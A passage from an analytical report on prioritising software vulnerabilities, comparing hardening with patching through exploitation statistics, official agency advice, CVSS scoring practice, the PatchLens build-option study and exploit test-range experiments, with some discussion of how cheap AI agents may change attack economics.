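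Network exposure without a login was by far the most common problem. The scanner flagged it in 1,373 servers, or 9.6%. Kraishan checked 42 of these by hand and judged 30 to be real. If that ratio holds for the rest, about 980 servers, or 6.8%, were exposed. After the same correction, command injection, a coding flaw in which a program runs text supplied by an attacker, affected only 0.18%. The scanner found no hidden instructions planted in tool descriptions, the most discussed attack on MCP.

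Three recurring lines of code account for most of the exposure. One makes the server accept connections from any network it is attached to, another lets any website call it, and the third turns off the login. Kraishan blames templates and frameworks that make these lines the easiest choice. The proposed remedy is for frameworks to accept only connections from the same machine by default, allow calls from any website only during development, and require a login unless the developer explicitly opts out.

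That diagnosis is plausible, but the census did not measure where the lines came from. A safer default might not have changed a server whose developer wrote a line turning off the login. Kraishan also read code and did not probe running servers, so some of the 980 may sit behind a firewall, and other servers may be exposed through settings outside their code. One person did all the hand-checking, and the margin of error runs from 5.4% to 7.9%.

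Better defaults are also slow to reach existing software. Among servers using an outdated MCP connection method, 44% had at least one finding that Kraishan rated high-severity, compared with 12% of those using the current method. Kraishan takes the outdated method as a sign of older, less maintained code.

### The order of work in official advice

Australia's advice comes closest to hardening first. On 9 April, ASD told organisations to ask whether each system needs its outside connection, and to restrict or isolate those that do. Daily patching came next on its list. ASD's 30 April update kept reducing exposure ahead of patching and cited British tests in which a divided network often stopped an AI model until a person gave it more guidance. ASD's August guidance for company boards gives the two more equal weight. *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance* (Gliddon, 2026)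 reports that securing attack surfaces (the parts of a system an attacker can reach) and reducing software flaws are both immediate priorities.

British advice on what to do first is largely about where to patch, though it is easy to misread as support for hardening. In May, Whitehouse told organisations in the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) to expect a rush of updates. The accompanying advice was to deal with internet-facing systems first, then prepare to patch faster and more often, and then look beyond patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* explains that organisations should patch devices at the edge of their network and then work inwards. Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* quotes the agency's recommendation to "put in place a policy to update by default".

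The June joint statement's numbered list puts reducing the attack surface first and faster patching second, followed by old systems, login controls and preparation for incidents. The head of NCSC New Zealand signed the statement, but *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from the same agency, lists frequent patching before reducing the attack surface. CSA Singapore did not sign the statement, and its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* puts patching internet-facing systems first among its immediate measures.

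An agency that endorses both orders within a year probably cares less about the order than about doing both. None of this advice tells an organisation to finish one item before starting the next. Still, it is practical to ask whether a system needs to be online before asking whether it is up to date, because taking an unneeded system off the internet requires no patch and still helps when the next flaw appears.

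### When the barrier has the flaw

One objection is that gateways and firewalls are also software and can have flaws of their own. In January 2024 Ivanti, which makes a widely used VPN gateway (a device that lets staff log in to a company's network from outside), disclosed two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Together, the flaws let an outsider skip the login and run commands on the gateway. Ivanti had no patch ready, so it offered a configuration change as a stopgap. Later that month, CISA warned that some attackers had found ways around the stopgap. On 31 January, the day Ivanti released its first patches, CISA gave federal agencies two days to disconnect the affected gateways. Agencies had to reset and update them before reconnecting.

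This case is awkward for a hardening-first policy because attackers got in through the gateway and the emergency setting failed. The last resort was also a form of hardening, but one that stops everyone from working. The PHP2Shell campaign, which took over two dozen firewalls, is a more recent example of attackers getting in through the device meant to keep them out.

People who favour hardening mostly accept the objection and answer that no one should rely on a single barrier. O'Brien wants protection at several points. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that as exploitable flaws multiply, segmentation becomes the main limit on how far an intruder can get. The Five Eyes agencies warn against depending on any single technology. The other half of the answer is to patch the barrier before anything behind it, in line with the NCSC's advice to start patching at the edge of the network.

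That answer works, but it abandons the harden-first approach for the devices that hardening depends on. Still, an organisation with 20 applications behind one gateway must update only the gateway within hours, and it gains some time to update the applications.

Following Lee's advice creates the same obligation. A hospital that puts a firewall in front of an unpatchable scanner has to keep the firewall patched for as long as the scanner is in use. The firewall is probably still worth adding, because its maker will issue patches and the scanner's maker won't.

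## The case for ranking flaws by exposure

A hospital with a scanner that nobody can patch should start with a firewall, and an office of ordinary laptops should probably start with automatic updates. Some people conclude from such cases that neither hardening nor patching deserves general priority. They argue that attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so most of the benefit comes from finding those few on machines that an attacker can reach. Once a team has found one, it should use whichever fix is quicker.

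Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, recommend ranking flaws by how likely exploitation is, how exposed the machine is and how far the damage could spread. People who hold this view often add that AI requires defenders to work faster but doesn't change what they should do. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, and the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, in *AI Hype vs. Reality*, both make this argument. According to Recorded Future, AI has worsened the old problems of deciding which patches come first and working through the backlog.

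Many of the companies that argue for ranking flaws by exposure sell rankings or the data behind them. CISA sells neither, and the deadlines in its June directive are based on much the same idea.

### How few flaws attackers exploit

The share of flaws exploited depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is longer than CISA's, and its latest counts are in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The security startup Root Evidence (2026) combined VulnCheck's list with CISA's, so its result is not independent of either. Empirical Security, which runs the EPSS model, counts any exploitation activity it observes and gives its total in *The KEV Paradox*.

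| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | Flaws under active attack in 2025, against that year's new CVEs | 446 of nearly 50,000 (0.9%) |
| VulnCheck | Flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, against CVEs published in those months | 495 (1.4%) |
| Root Evidence | CVEs published since 2018 with confirmed exploitation | 3,769 of 253,912 (1.5%) |
| Empirical Security | All CVEs with observed exploitation activity | Over 17,000 (about 6%) |

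Even by the highest figure, about 94% of flaws show no sign of an attack. But by that same figure, CISA's catalogue, which had 1,477 entries when Empirical Security made the comparison, covered at most 8.7% of the flaws that attackers had tried to exploit.

VulnCheck's ratio has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026. The ratio fell because the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The Zero Day Clock's operators refuse to divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds entries without adding attacks. The plain count is also more useful to a defender. In six months VulnCheck added fewer than three exploited flaws a day, and most organisations don't run most of the software involved.

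The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication has barely changed. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck, which groups flaws by half-year, gives 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

The flaws that AI helped to find don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. VulnCheck checked 1,061 of them against its list of exploited flaws and found 14 matches, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. That is reassuring about the flaws already published, but many others were still secret, so attackers couldn't copy them from an announcement. Of 1,611 AI findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, only 27 had a patch by 21 July, according to Garrity (2026).

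A flaw ranked low today may need a higher rank later. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 304 had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of exploitation, and 148 of those for more than a year. Root Evidence found that the median gap between a patch and the first confirmed attack was 116 days in 2026, through mid-July. Mandiant's mean of −7 days is far lower, but a few very early attacks may account for it, and Root Evidence seems to have measured only flaws that were patched before they were attacked.

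### What scanners find on live networks

These percentages describe the public catalogue, but the flaws on an organisation's own machines are generally more likely to be exploited. Empirical Security's *The 500 Organization Reality Check* (2026) revisits a 2021 study of 3.5 million machines at more than 500 organisations. Of all published flaws, 63% had an EPSS score below 1%, compared with 39% of the flaws that scanners found on those machines. Almost 12% of the flaws found on the machines scored above 10%. The scores are probably higher there because attackers prefer widely used software, which most organisations have installed.

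The same study shows why EPSS scores alone aren't enough to rank flaws. On 95% of the machines, at least one flaw scored above 10%, so a team that used 10% as its threshold for urgency would have to treat nearly every machine as urgent.

The KEV catalogue narrows the list much further. In 2022 data covering 9.6 million machines, 96% of organisations had at least one KEV flaw still open, but KEV flaws made up only about 1% of all open flaws. The median organisation closes about 15% of its open flaws each month. If KEV flaws took no more work than others, it could close all its KEV flaws with about two days' ordinary effort. Verizon's median of 43 days suggests that organisations either don't fix these flaws first or have trouble with the last few machines.

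Both datasets predate cheap AI agents. Empirical Security argues that the situation has since worsened, because researchers published 48,185 CVEs in 2025, up from roughly 18,000 a year at the time of the first study. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation.

Ranking by severity shortens the list much less. In its announcement of the fifth version of EPSS, Empirical Security (2026) reports that a rule to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more can cover over half of all published flaws. The company also tested how well each version of EPSS ranks the flaws that attackers exploit above the rest. A random order scores about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The old version scored 0.514 and the new one 0.633, so EPSS is far better than guessing but still misplaces many flaws.

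### How a team would combine the signals

CISA's deadlines use KEV status, exposure, automation and impact, but not EPSS. Empirical Security suggests starting with the KEV catalogue, then adding flaws with other evidence of exploitation, then using EPSS for the remainder. The two methods fit together:

1. List the flaws that a scanner finds on the organisation's own machines. This alone removes most of the catalogue, because only about a third of published CVEs ever turn up on company networks.
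2. Mark the machines that outsiders can reach over a public network.
3. Look up each flaw's deadline in CISA's table.
4. Use EPSS to order flaws that share a deadline, and move up any with a high score or fresh reports of attacks.
5. For each flaw at the top, compare how long the patch and the hardening would take, and do the quicker one.

The second step is the hard one. CISA aims to publish the other three answers, but each agency has to work out its own exposure, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA requires agencies to confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter, but a change to one firewall rule can make a server reachable between checks.

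This view differs from the other two in its last step. Qualys, which sells patching tools, likewise says in its advice on meeting the three-day deadline that patching is not the only option and that a team can close the exposure before the patch arrives.

### Three flaws on three systems

Take an invented company with one serious flaw on each of three servers. Any of the flaws would give an attacker total control.

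| Server | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | CISA deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 9.8 | 0.5% | No | No | Yes | 60 days |
| Staff wiki | 8.8 | 40% | Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| File transfer | 8.1 | 25% | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |

Ranking by severity puts the payroll server first and the file-transfer server last, while ranking by KEV status or EPSS puts the wiki first. The file-transfer server moves to the top only when the team takes exposure into account, and its deadline is then three days in CERT/CC's version of the table.

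Four partner companies send data through the file-transfer server, and testing the patch with all of them would take a week. A firewall rule that admits only those four takes an hour, so the team adds the rule before patching. That ends the public exposure and extends the deadline to 60 days. The wiki's patch takes twenty minutes, so the team patches it before hardening it. The payroll server can wait for its regular monthly update.

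If CISA added the file-transfer server's flaw to the KEV catalogue, the team would lose the extra time it has to patch that server, so the team should start testing the patch at once instead of on day 59.

The payroll server could also be less safe than its rank implies, because the "exposed" column records only what strangers can reach from outside, and an intruder who gets into the wiki may be able to reach the server from there. Empirical Security warns in its research notes against letting reachability create a false sense of security. The wiki and the payroll server should be on separate parts of the network before anyone relies on the 60 days.

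The file-transfer flaw's score of 25% covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so this company's own risk is lower, and the difference can be very large. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never show up in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one in ten.

### Would cheap agents change the ranking?

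All the evidence behind these rankings comes from past attacks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small security vendor, objects that EPSS is trained on observed exploitation, so it must lag behind new kinds of AI-assisted attack. The KEV catalogue has the same limitation.

Attackers may have ignored most flaws because they were short of time, not because the flaws were useless. According to Recorded Future, an attacker has to confirm the flaw, build a reliable exploit, match it to a target and fit it into an attack that is worth the effort. Suppose an exploit works on one server in 2,000 and each success is worth $1,000 to the attacker. An attempt is then worth 50 cents on average. Nobody would spend $20 of labour on that, but an attacker using an agent that costs 10 cents per attempt would make a profit. A flaw with no recorded attacks can therefore become profitable to exploit when the price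 of an attempt falls.

Such agents have many published exploits to try. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs published in 2025. Those CVEs make up over a fifth of that year's total and are more than twenty times the number that Recorded Future saw under attack. Some of the exploit code doesn't work, and AI-written code accounts for much of the recent growth. But a broken exploit may be less of an obstacle to an agent that can test and repair code than to a busy criminal. Quantro also found that agents could exploit many flaws with low EPSS scores.

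Rapid7, another security company, replies that AI doesn't turn every flaw into a working exploit, because preconditions such as reachable code still have to hold. If that is right, cheap agents weaken rankings based on past attacks much more than those based on exposure. Agents still can't attack a server that strangers can't reach, even at 10 cents an attempt. For exposed servers, though, a low EPSS score would become a poor reason to wait.

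### Why steady counts settle little so far

VulnCheck interprets its own numbers as showing that AI's effect has been "real but modest" and overhyped. Other counts suggest a larger effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. It found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026). Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws that were exploited had already risen from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

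These counts differ in what they include, and Google's covers two months that VulnCheck's doesn't. Neither isolates the effect of cheap agents. Monthly disclosures doubled during Google's eight months, so attackers had more flaws to choose from, with or without AI. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to fast attacks on serious flaws that already had patches. This emphasis on speed fits the view that the fundamentals haven't changed.

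A steady count could also hide a real change, because it includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, where it saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue. According to an earlier VulnCheck report, *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), the company often had evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA listed the flaw.

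Which flaws get noticed also depends on who is watching. Patchstack and Wordfence, which issue CVE numbers for flaws in WordPress plugins, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. Content management systems such as WordPress made up a third of the list. That may reflect attackers' preferences, but it may partly reflect how closely these companies watch WordPress. An agent that breaks into one company through an obscure product might leave nothing for any of these observers to find. Some flaws can't appear under their own CVE numbers. On 5 October, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were already in public use but had no entry in the official list.

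VulnCheck's figures stop in June, and the company says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will eventually follow the growth in CVEs. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. Investigators probably miss some attackers' use of AI, but if the true share is anywhere near 8%, the counts still mostly describe attacks without agents. They therefore can't refute a forecast about what happens when agents are common. They don't support it either, since they would look just as steady if agents never reached the neglected flaws. Better evidence would be a rise in attacks on old, low-EPSS flaws in unglamorous software, recorded by sensors that were already set up to detect them.

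Regular updates reduce risk with little effort. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* suggests that software makers are fixing more flaws in each new version but not releasing versions more often. If so, a team that installs every routine release removes many low-priority flaws without ranking them, and needs the ranking mainly to decide which flaws can't wait for the next release.

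## How many exploits need an optional feature or a login

Rapid7 responded to fears about cheap agents by arguing that an exploit still fails when one of its preconditions is missing. This helps defenders only if many exploits depend on something defenders can remove without breaking their own systems. The best case is a feature that is off by default, like Tomcat's write setting, because most installations are then safe without any changes. No study gives a reliable overall rate of exploits that need such a feature.

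The closest evidence is a 2026 study that measured build options in three open-source projects. Its headline figures are easy to misread as showing that hardening is extremely effective.

### How PatchLens works

Programs written in C often have optional code that whoever compiles the program can leave out. The Linux kernel has more than ten thousand options for choosing what to include. A flaw in code left out of a kernel doesn't affect machines running that kernel.

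Paixão, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis*, built a tool called PatchLens that works out which options a build must have to contain a given flaw. It starts from the patch, because the lines that a patch changes show where the flaw was. It never has to compile or attack anything, and takes about a twentieth of a second per Linux patch. The steps are:

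1. Find each place in the source code that the patch changed.
2. Work outwards from that place and collect every surrounding instruction of the form "include this only if option A is on". All of them must hold, so PatchLens joins them with AND.
3. Work out when the build includes the file at all. For Linux, this means reading the build instructions in the file's own folder, then in the folder above, and so on to the top, adding each condition with AND.
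4. Join the formulas for the different places with OR, because a build that contains any of them may contain the flaw.
5. Simplify the result.

The third step matters because most of the logic that selects Linux features is in the build instructions, not the code itself. For a file in the kernel's support for NFC, the short-range radio in contactless cards, it gives roughly "networking AND NFC". If the simplified formula is always true, the flaw is in every build.

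The paper's main example is CVE-2015-1421, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10. A remote attacker could use it to crash a Linux machine, but only if the kernel included SCTP, a network protocol that most people never use. The CVE description doesn't mention this requirement. The kernel developers' default configurations for five common processor types leave SCTP out, but Linux distributions choose their own options, so an administrator would have to check the installed kernel.

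### What it found

The researchers ran PatchLens on patches for Linux, for the audio and video toolkit FFmpeg, and for PHP.

| | Linux | FFmpeg | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches tried | 1,192 | 289 | 100 |
| Patches analysed successfully | 1,057 | 280 | 68 |
| Flaws present in every build | 66 (6.2%) | 0 | 27 (39.7%) |
| Average number of options in the formula | 1.84 | 3.23 | 1.04 |

The formulas look trustworthy. Two members of the team independently worked out the formulas for 500 patches by hand and found that none of PatchLens's were wrong, though 27 were too broad. PatchLens leaves out any condition it can't interpret, which makes a flaw look more widespread than it is. Such omissions would make the 6.2% too high.

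The patches that PatchLens couldn't analyse are a bigger problem, at least for PHP. PHP's share would be 59% if all 32 of its unanalysed patches fixed flaws present in every build, and 27% if none did. Linux's share would rise only to 17% if all of its unanalysed patches fixed such flaws. PatchLens also doesn't trace a change in a shared header file to all the files that use it, so it may miss some widespread flaws. The sample contains only patches that the researchers could download from public collections, and about three-quarters of the entries in the National Vulnerability Database don't link to a patch.

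Even so, the Linux result is fairly robust. At least five out of six Linux flaws in this sample depended on some build option.

### Optional features are often on

Settings can stop fewer than 94% of Linux flaws in practice, because some of the options involved can't reasonably be turned off. The options that appear most often in the Linux formulas are general networking (77 flaws), the internet protocols (51), the x86 processor family (48) and USB (45). A web server needs the first two, and avoiding the third would require a different processor.

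FFmpeg's zero is even less useful. Of its 280 flaws, 210 depended on the library that encodes and decodes audio and video, which most people install FFmpeg to use. A developer can build FFmpeg without that library, so the flaws aren't in every build, but they are in nearly every build anyone would want. The differences between the three projects reflect how finely their developers divided the code into options, and are a poor guide to how safe a typical installation is.

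It also matters whether a formula contains ANDs or ORs. If a flaw needs networking AND NFC, switching off NFC is enough. If it needs option A OR option B, the defender has to switch off both. The Linux formulas contain 656 ANDs and 294 ORs, which is good for defenders. FFmpeg's contain 283 ANDs and 341 ORs, and one FFmpeg file is included in the build if any of 51 options is on. A long list of options in a formula may therefore mean the flaw is hard to avoid.

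The Linux kernel's two built-in file servers, NFS (8.04) and SMB (8.00), had the highest average CVSS scores among Linux options linked to at least five flaws. Both are well worth leaving out on a machine that doesn't share files with other machines.

But most administrators install a ready-made kernel and never see these options. Changing one means compiling a new kernel, which few organisations want to maintain. Administrators can more easily disable a feature that the distributor has packaged as a separate module, by stopping the module from loading. PatchLens counts those modules as present, so it doesn't show how often this would work. It also doesn't cover ordinary settings like Tomcat's, because administrators change those after the build.

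Flaws present in every build also tended to do more damage. Paixão and colleagues compared CVSS impact scores, which measure the harm from a successful attack, and found an average of 5.94 for these flaws against 4.76 for the whole set. A gap that large is probably not due to chance, but the way they pooled the data may account for some of it. PHP supplied 27 of the 93 flaws in every build but only 5% of all the flaws analysed, so the gap would widen if PHP flaws score high in general. They also mixed scores from CVSS versions 2 and 3, whose impact scales have different maximums (about 10 and about 6). If the gap is real, hardening is less useful, because the flaws that no build option can remove are more harmful than average.

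### What the CVE entry leaves out

To use any of this, an administrator has to know which option a flaw needs. Of the 1,405 flaws that PatchLens had analysed, only 1.5% had descriptions that named even one of the options involved, and on average a description named 0.9% of them.

The true position is probably a little better than that, because the search looked for the option's technical name, such as CONFIG_KVM, or something very close to it. The description of one flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, begins "A flaw was found in KVM". A Linux expert would know from this which option to check, but the search probably wouldn't have counted it. Software that compares an inventory with a list of flaws can't make that inference reliably, which is why the researchers want CVE entries to include the formula.

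### The io_uring case

The Linux feature io_uring, which is normally on, lets a program send the kernel many read and write requests at once, making some databases and servers faster. A defender who turns it off loses that speed but avoids the flaws that depend on it. Those flaws had an average CVSS score of 6.93 in the PatchLens data, fourth among the Linux options.

Google pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. In June 2023 it reported that 60% of the exploits submitted used io_uring. It switched the feature off in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

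Google's restriction made every io_uring flaw harder to exploit. But the 60% partly reflects where researchers chose to look. They were working for money, io_uring was new and complicated, and finding one flaw in a feature is a good reason to look there for another. Without io_uring, they would presumably have moved on to the next most promising part of the kernel, so the restriction may not have cut the number of working exploits by 60%. An attacker also generally needs to be running code on the machine before they can use an io_uring flaw, so this kind of hardening limits what an intruder can do after getting in.

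### What exploited flaws require

The PatchLens figures cover published flaws, most of which attackers never exploit. The KEV catalogue is the best-documented source on the flaws they do exploit. Aviatrix, which sells cloud network security, looked up the CVSS fields for all 1,612 entries added by 5 June 2026.

| What the exploited flaw needed | KEV entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 1,150 | 71.3% |
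| No login, and the attack works over a network | 977 | 60.6% |
| The same, with no user action and low complexity | 670 | 41.6% |

Attackers could exploit 1,174 of the flaws over a network, and 977 of those needed no login. Only about one in six required the attacker to have an account first. That small share is the closest the published figures come to measuring how many exploits a product's own login would stop.

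Logins can still help. The CVSS field records only whether an attacker needs a login to the vulnerable software itself. A separate login gateway helps most when the flaw needs no login, because the software itself doesn't keep strangers from reaching the faulty code.

However, a gateway couldn't have helped with all 977. The catalogue includes 140 browser flaws, which attackers typically exploit when a user visits a malicious page, so blocking incoming connections doesn't stop them. Another 273 entries (16.9%) concern VPNs and other network equipment, which is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a gateway, because this equipment is often the gateway itself. Aviatrix points out that this is nearly as many entries as for Windows (284), although far fewer of these devices are in use.

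An attacker who starts without an account may still be able to exploit the 462 entries that require some kind of account. About a quarter of the catalogue is flaws that an attacker can exploit only from the machine itself, and Aviatrix describes these as typically later steps in an exploit chain. By then the attacker already has an account, or the equivalent, from an earlier flaw.

The share of entries that met all the conditions in the table's last row was 38% to 40% in 2021 to 2023, then 50% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 45% in early 2026. Aviatrix concludes that attackers increasingly pick easy targets. The share does seem to have jumped in 2024, but it has fallen slightly since. The recent figures are also incomplete, and may over-represent attacks over the internet, which probably come to light sooner.

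### Why runZero's figure is lower

In Beardsley's analysis for the security company runZero, only 483 of the 1,488 entries then in the catalogue (32%) passed his test for immediate entry. His test and the strictest filter in Aviatrix's analysis both require that the attack works over a network, without a login or any action by a user. Beardsley also requires that the attacker can alter the system's data at will, which CVSS records as a high impact on integrity. He does not consider how complex the attack is.

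The last dozen flaws that CISA added in 2025 show the difference. Five of them pass Aviatrix's conditions and four pass Beardsley's, close to the proportions in the full catalogue. These are some of the twelve:

| KEV entry | What the CVSS fields say | Aviatrix's conditions | Beardsley's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, several products | Network attack, no login, full control | Pass | Pass |
| MongoDB database | Network attack, no login, but the attacker can only read data | Pass | Fail |
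| Digiever video recorder | Network attack, needs an ordinary account | Fail | Fail |
| Google Chromium browser | Needs a user to do something | Fail | Fail |
| WinRAR | Needs a user to do something on the machine | Fail | Fail |

The MongoDB flaw accounts for the whole gap in this sample. It let an attacker read the server's memory but not change anything. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the count. Beardsley wants to know which flaws give an attacker a foothold, and this one doesn't do so directly. A company with customer records in that memory would still want to know that an attacker could read them without logging in.

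Filters like these can also let in the wrong flaws. One of the four entries that pass Beardsley's test is for malicious code planted in ASUS's update software. It is classified as a network attack that needs nothing from the victim, but a stranger couldn't simply aim it at a chosen server.

A firewall rule or a gateway could have stopped many of the attacks counted in the 32% and 41.6% figures, so neither figure is the share of attacks that hardening can't stop. Sometimes changing a setting is enough. Beardsley lists three KEV entries that were password problems, including an insecure default password in an Acronis product, and thinks they were probably easy to fix even without a patch.

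### Attackers prefer flaws with few preconditions

Even if most published flaws need an optional feature, most attacks may not. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws, of which 800 need a feature that few people switch on and 200 affect every installation. Attackers exploit 1% of the flaws that need the feature, because so few targets have it, and 10% of the flaws that don't. They therefore exploit 8 flaws that need the feature and 20 that don't. The feature is needed for 80% of the published flaws but only 29% of the exploited ones, so someone who used the 80% to judge the value of leaving the feature off would greatly overestimate it.

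The percentages are invented, but there is evidence that attackers choose this way. Ransomware groups depend on using the same methods against many victims, so they have more reason than most attackers to avoid exploits that work only under particular conditions. Of the 325 KEV entries that CISA links to ransomware, 54.2% met all four of Aviatrix's conditions, compared with 41.6% of the whole catalogue.

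The KEV catalogue has the opposite bias and understates how much existing defaults help. If a safe default leaves almost nobody exposed to a flaw, attackers don't bother exploiting it, so the flaw never enters the catalogue.

For a defender deciding what to do next, the catalogue is still the better guide, because those safe defaults are already in place. The defender needs to know how many of the remaining attacks another hour of hardening would stop. Running PatchLens on the 26 KEV entries for Linux would help answer this. Comparing their formulas with the 6.2% for Linux flaws in general would show how strongly attackers favour flaws that are in every build.

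Cheap agents could weaken this selection effect by making it worthwhile to try exploits that rarely work. A larger share of exploited flaws may then need an unusual setting. Hardening would look more effective in the statistics, but only because attackers were making more attempts that were likely to fail.

### Severity scores assume the vulnerable setting

All the KEV percentages above come from CVSS fields, which by design mostly don't record whether an attack needs an optional feature. FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 tells scorers that if an attack needs a specific configuration, they should assume the software is configured that way, provided the configuration is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if it deliberately makes the target vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or if it goes against the maker's documented guidance. A flaw in an upload feature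 that is off by default therefore gets the same score as a flaw in one that is always on, as long as turning the feature on is normal.

People who scored flaws used to take defaults into account. FIRST's *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, an early introduction to CVSS, describes a rival SANS scale that considered whether a flaw was present in default configurations, and a CERT/CC scale that considered an attack's preconditions. Version 2 of CVSS let scorers mark a flaw as harder to exploit if it affected only unusual settings. *Autosploit* (Moscovich, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a flaw in the file-sharing software Samba that scored just 6.0, partly for this reason. Version 3.0 still mentioned configuration settings in its definition of complexity, but version 3.1 removed the mention.

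A reasonable argument for the current rule is that a published score has to serve everyone, including administrators who have switched the feature on. If the score were lower because most people are safe, those administrators might put off an urgent patch.

FIRST's solution is for each organisation to adjust the score itself. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification has a separate group of environmental fields, where a company can record security controls that would reduce the harm from an attack. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. But it also says that a company still gets a complete score if it leaves the extra fields empty. A busy team can therefore copy the published score without noticing that it has skipped the step that accounts for its own settings.

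The Attack Requirements field in version 4.0 should help, since it is set to "Present" for Tomcat's upload flaw. The other value, "None", means an attacker can expect the exploit to work on all or most installations, according to CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements*.

The field is too coarse to give the missing rate, though, because it doesn't record what the condition is or how many installations meet it. A flaw that needs a feature enabled in three-quarters of installations could be marked "None", because that is most of them. "Present" also covers conditions that have nothing to do with settings. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, explains the value as meaning that an attack needs a particular configuration, but it also mentions an attacker who has to control part of the network path to the user. Counting the flaws marked "Present" would therefore mix features that an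 administrator can switch off with circumstances outside the administrator's control.

Neither KEV analysis used the new Attack Requirements field. Aviatrix used version 3 scores wherever they existed, and Beardsley converted version 4.0 scores to version 3.1, which has no equivalent field.

Aviatrix found that 93.9% of KEV entries had low complexity and took this to mean "no special conditions". It writes that the 41.6% that met all its conditions need only a reachable host that answers. The Tomcat flaw is a counterexample, because its version 3 score puts it in that 41.6% even though the default write setting stops it. At most 670 of the 1,612 exploited flaws need only a server that the attacker can reach. The real number is lower, but nobody can calculate it from these scores.

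### Trying exploits on test machines

Holm and Sommestad (2017) took a more direct approach in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, running exploits against 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, a closed network for security experiments. Eight of 1,223 attempts succeeded, and all eight used the same exploit, for a Windows flaw from 2008.

Three years later, in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe reported a larger test on 1,179 machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They scanned each machine for flaws and looked up matching exploits in Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools. Before each attempt, they restored the machine to its scanned state and, for attacks on servers, checked that they could reach it. If an exploit needed a user to open a file or visit a page, their software imitated the user.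 They discarded attempts that went wrong for technical reasons, such as a faulty virtual machine.

After that preparation, 185 of 5,839 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Only 37 of the 194 exploits worked at least once. Success rates varied widely between exploits. The one for the 2008 Windows flaw worked in 40 of 53 attempts, while one for a 2006 Windows flaw worked in 5 of 232.

The published 97% failure rate doesn't separate failures by cause, so it's unclear how many were due to configuration. Some machines may not have had the flaw, because scanners raise false alarms. The researchers also left most of each exploit's settings at their defaults, although one exploit had 52 settings. A skilled attacker would have adjusted some of these. Holm and Sommestad had similarly concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't tune their tools.

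Many public exploits are also of poor quality. *AEAS* (2025), which describes a system for assessing exploits, includes a manual review of more than 600 candidate exploits for 47 flaws. Only 51.4% could do what they were supposed to. The rest didn't work, were incomplete, or only demonstrated that the flaw existed. Metasploit's exploits are probably better on average, since its maintainers review them, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the Swedish test. Still, an attempt can fail because the exploit is bad, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of a good defence.

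The causes of failure matter more now than they did in 2020. Agents that repair exploits should make some failures rarer, but they can't make an exploit work when the feature it needs is missing. The old 3.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed today. Failures caused by missing preconditions would persist, but their share of the 97% is unknown.

### Changing one condition at a time

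Autosploit, the system that Moscovich and colleagues built, can separate these causes. It starts with a machine on which an exploit works, changes the machine's configuration, and tries the exploit again. If the exploit now fails, the change must have removed something the exploit needed.

The test machine was an old Linux system built to be vulnerable for training. It had 642 conditions that could be changed, such as installed programs, running services, firewall rules and file permissions. Each test took about 45 seconds, so testing every condition separately would have taken eight hours per exploit. Autosploit instead changes a group of conditions at once. If the exploit still works, none of them mattered and Autosploit can ignore the entire group. If the exploit fails, Autosploit keeps halving the group until it finds the cause. If *d* of *n* conditions matter, this takes roughly *d*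 × log₂(*n*/*d*) tests. For three conditions out of 642, that is about 23 tests, or 17 minutes.

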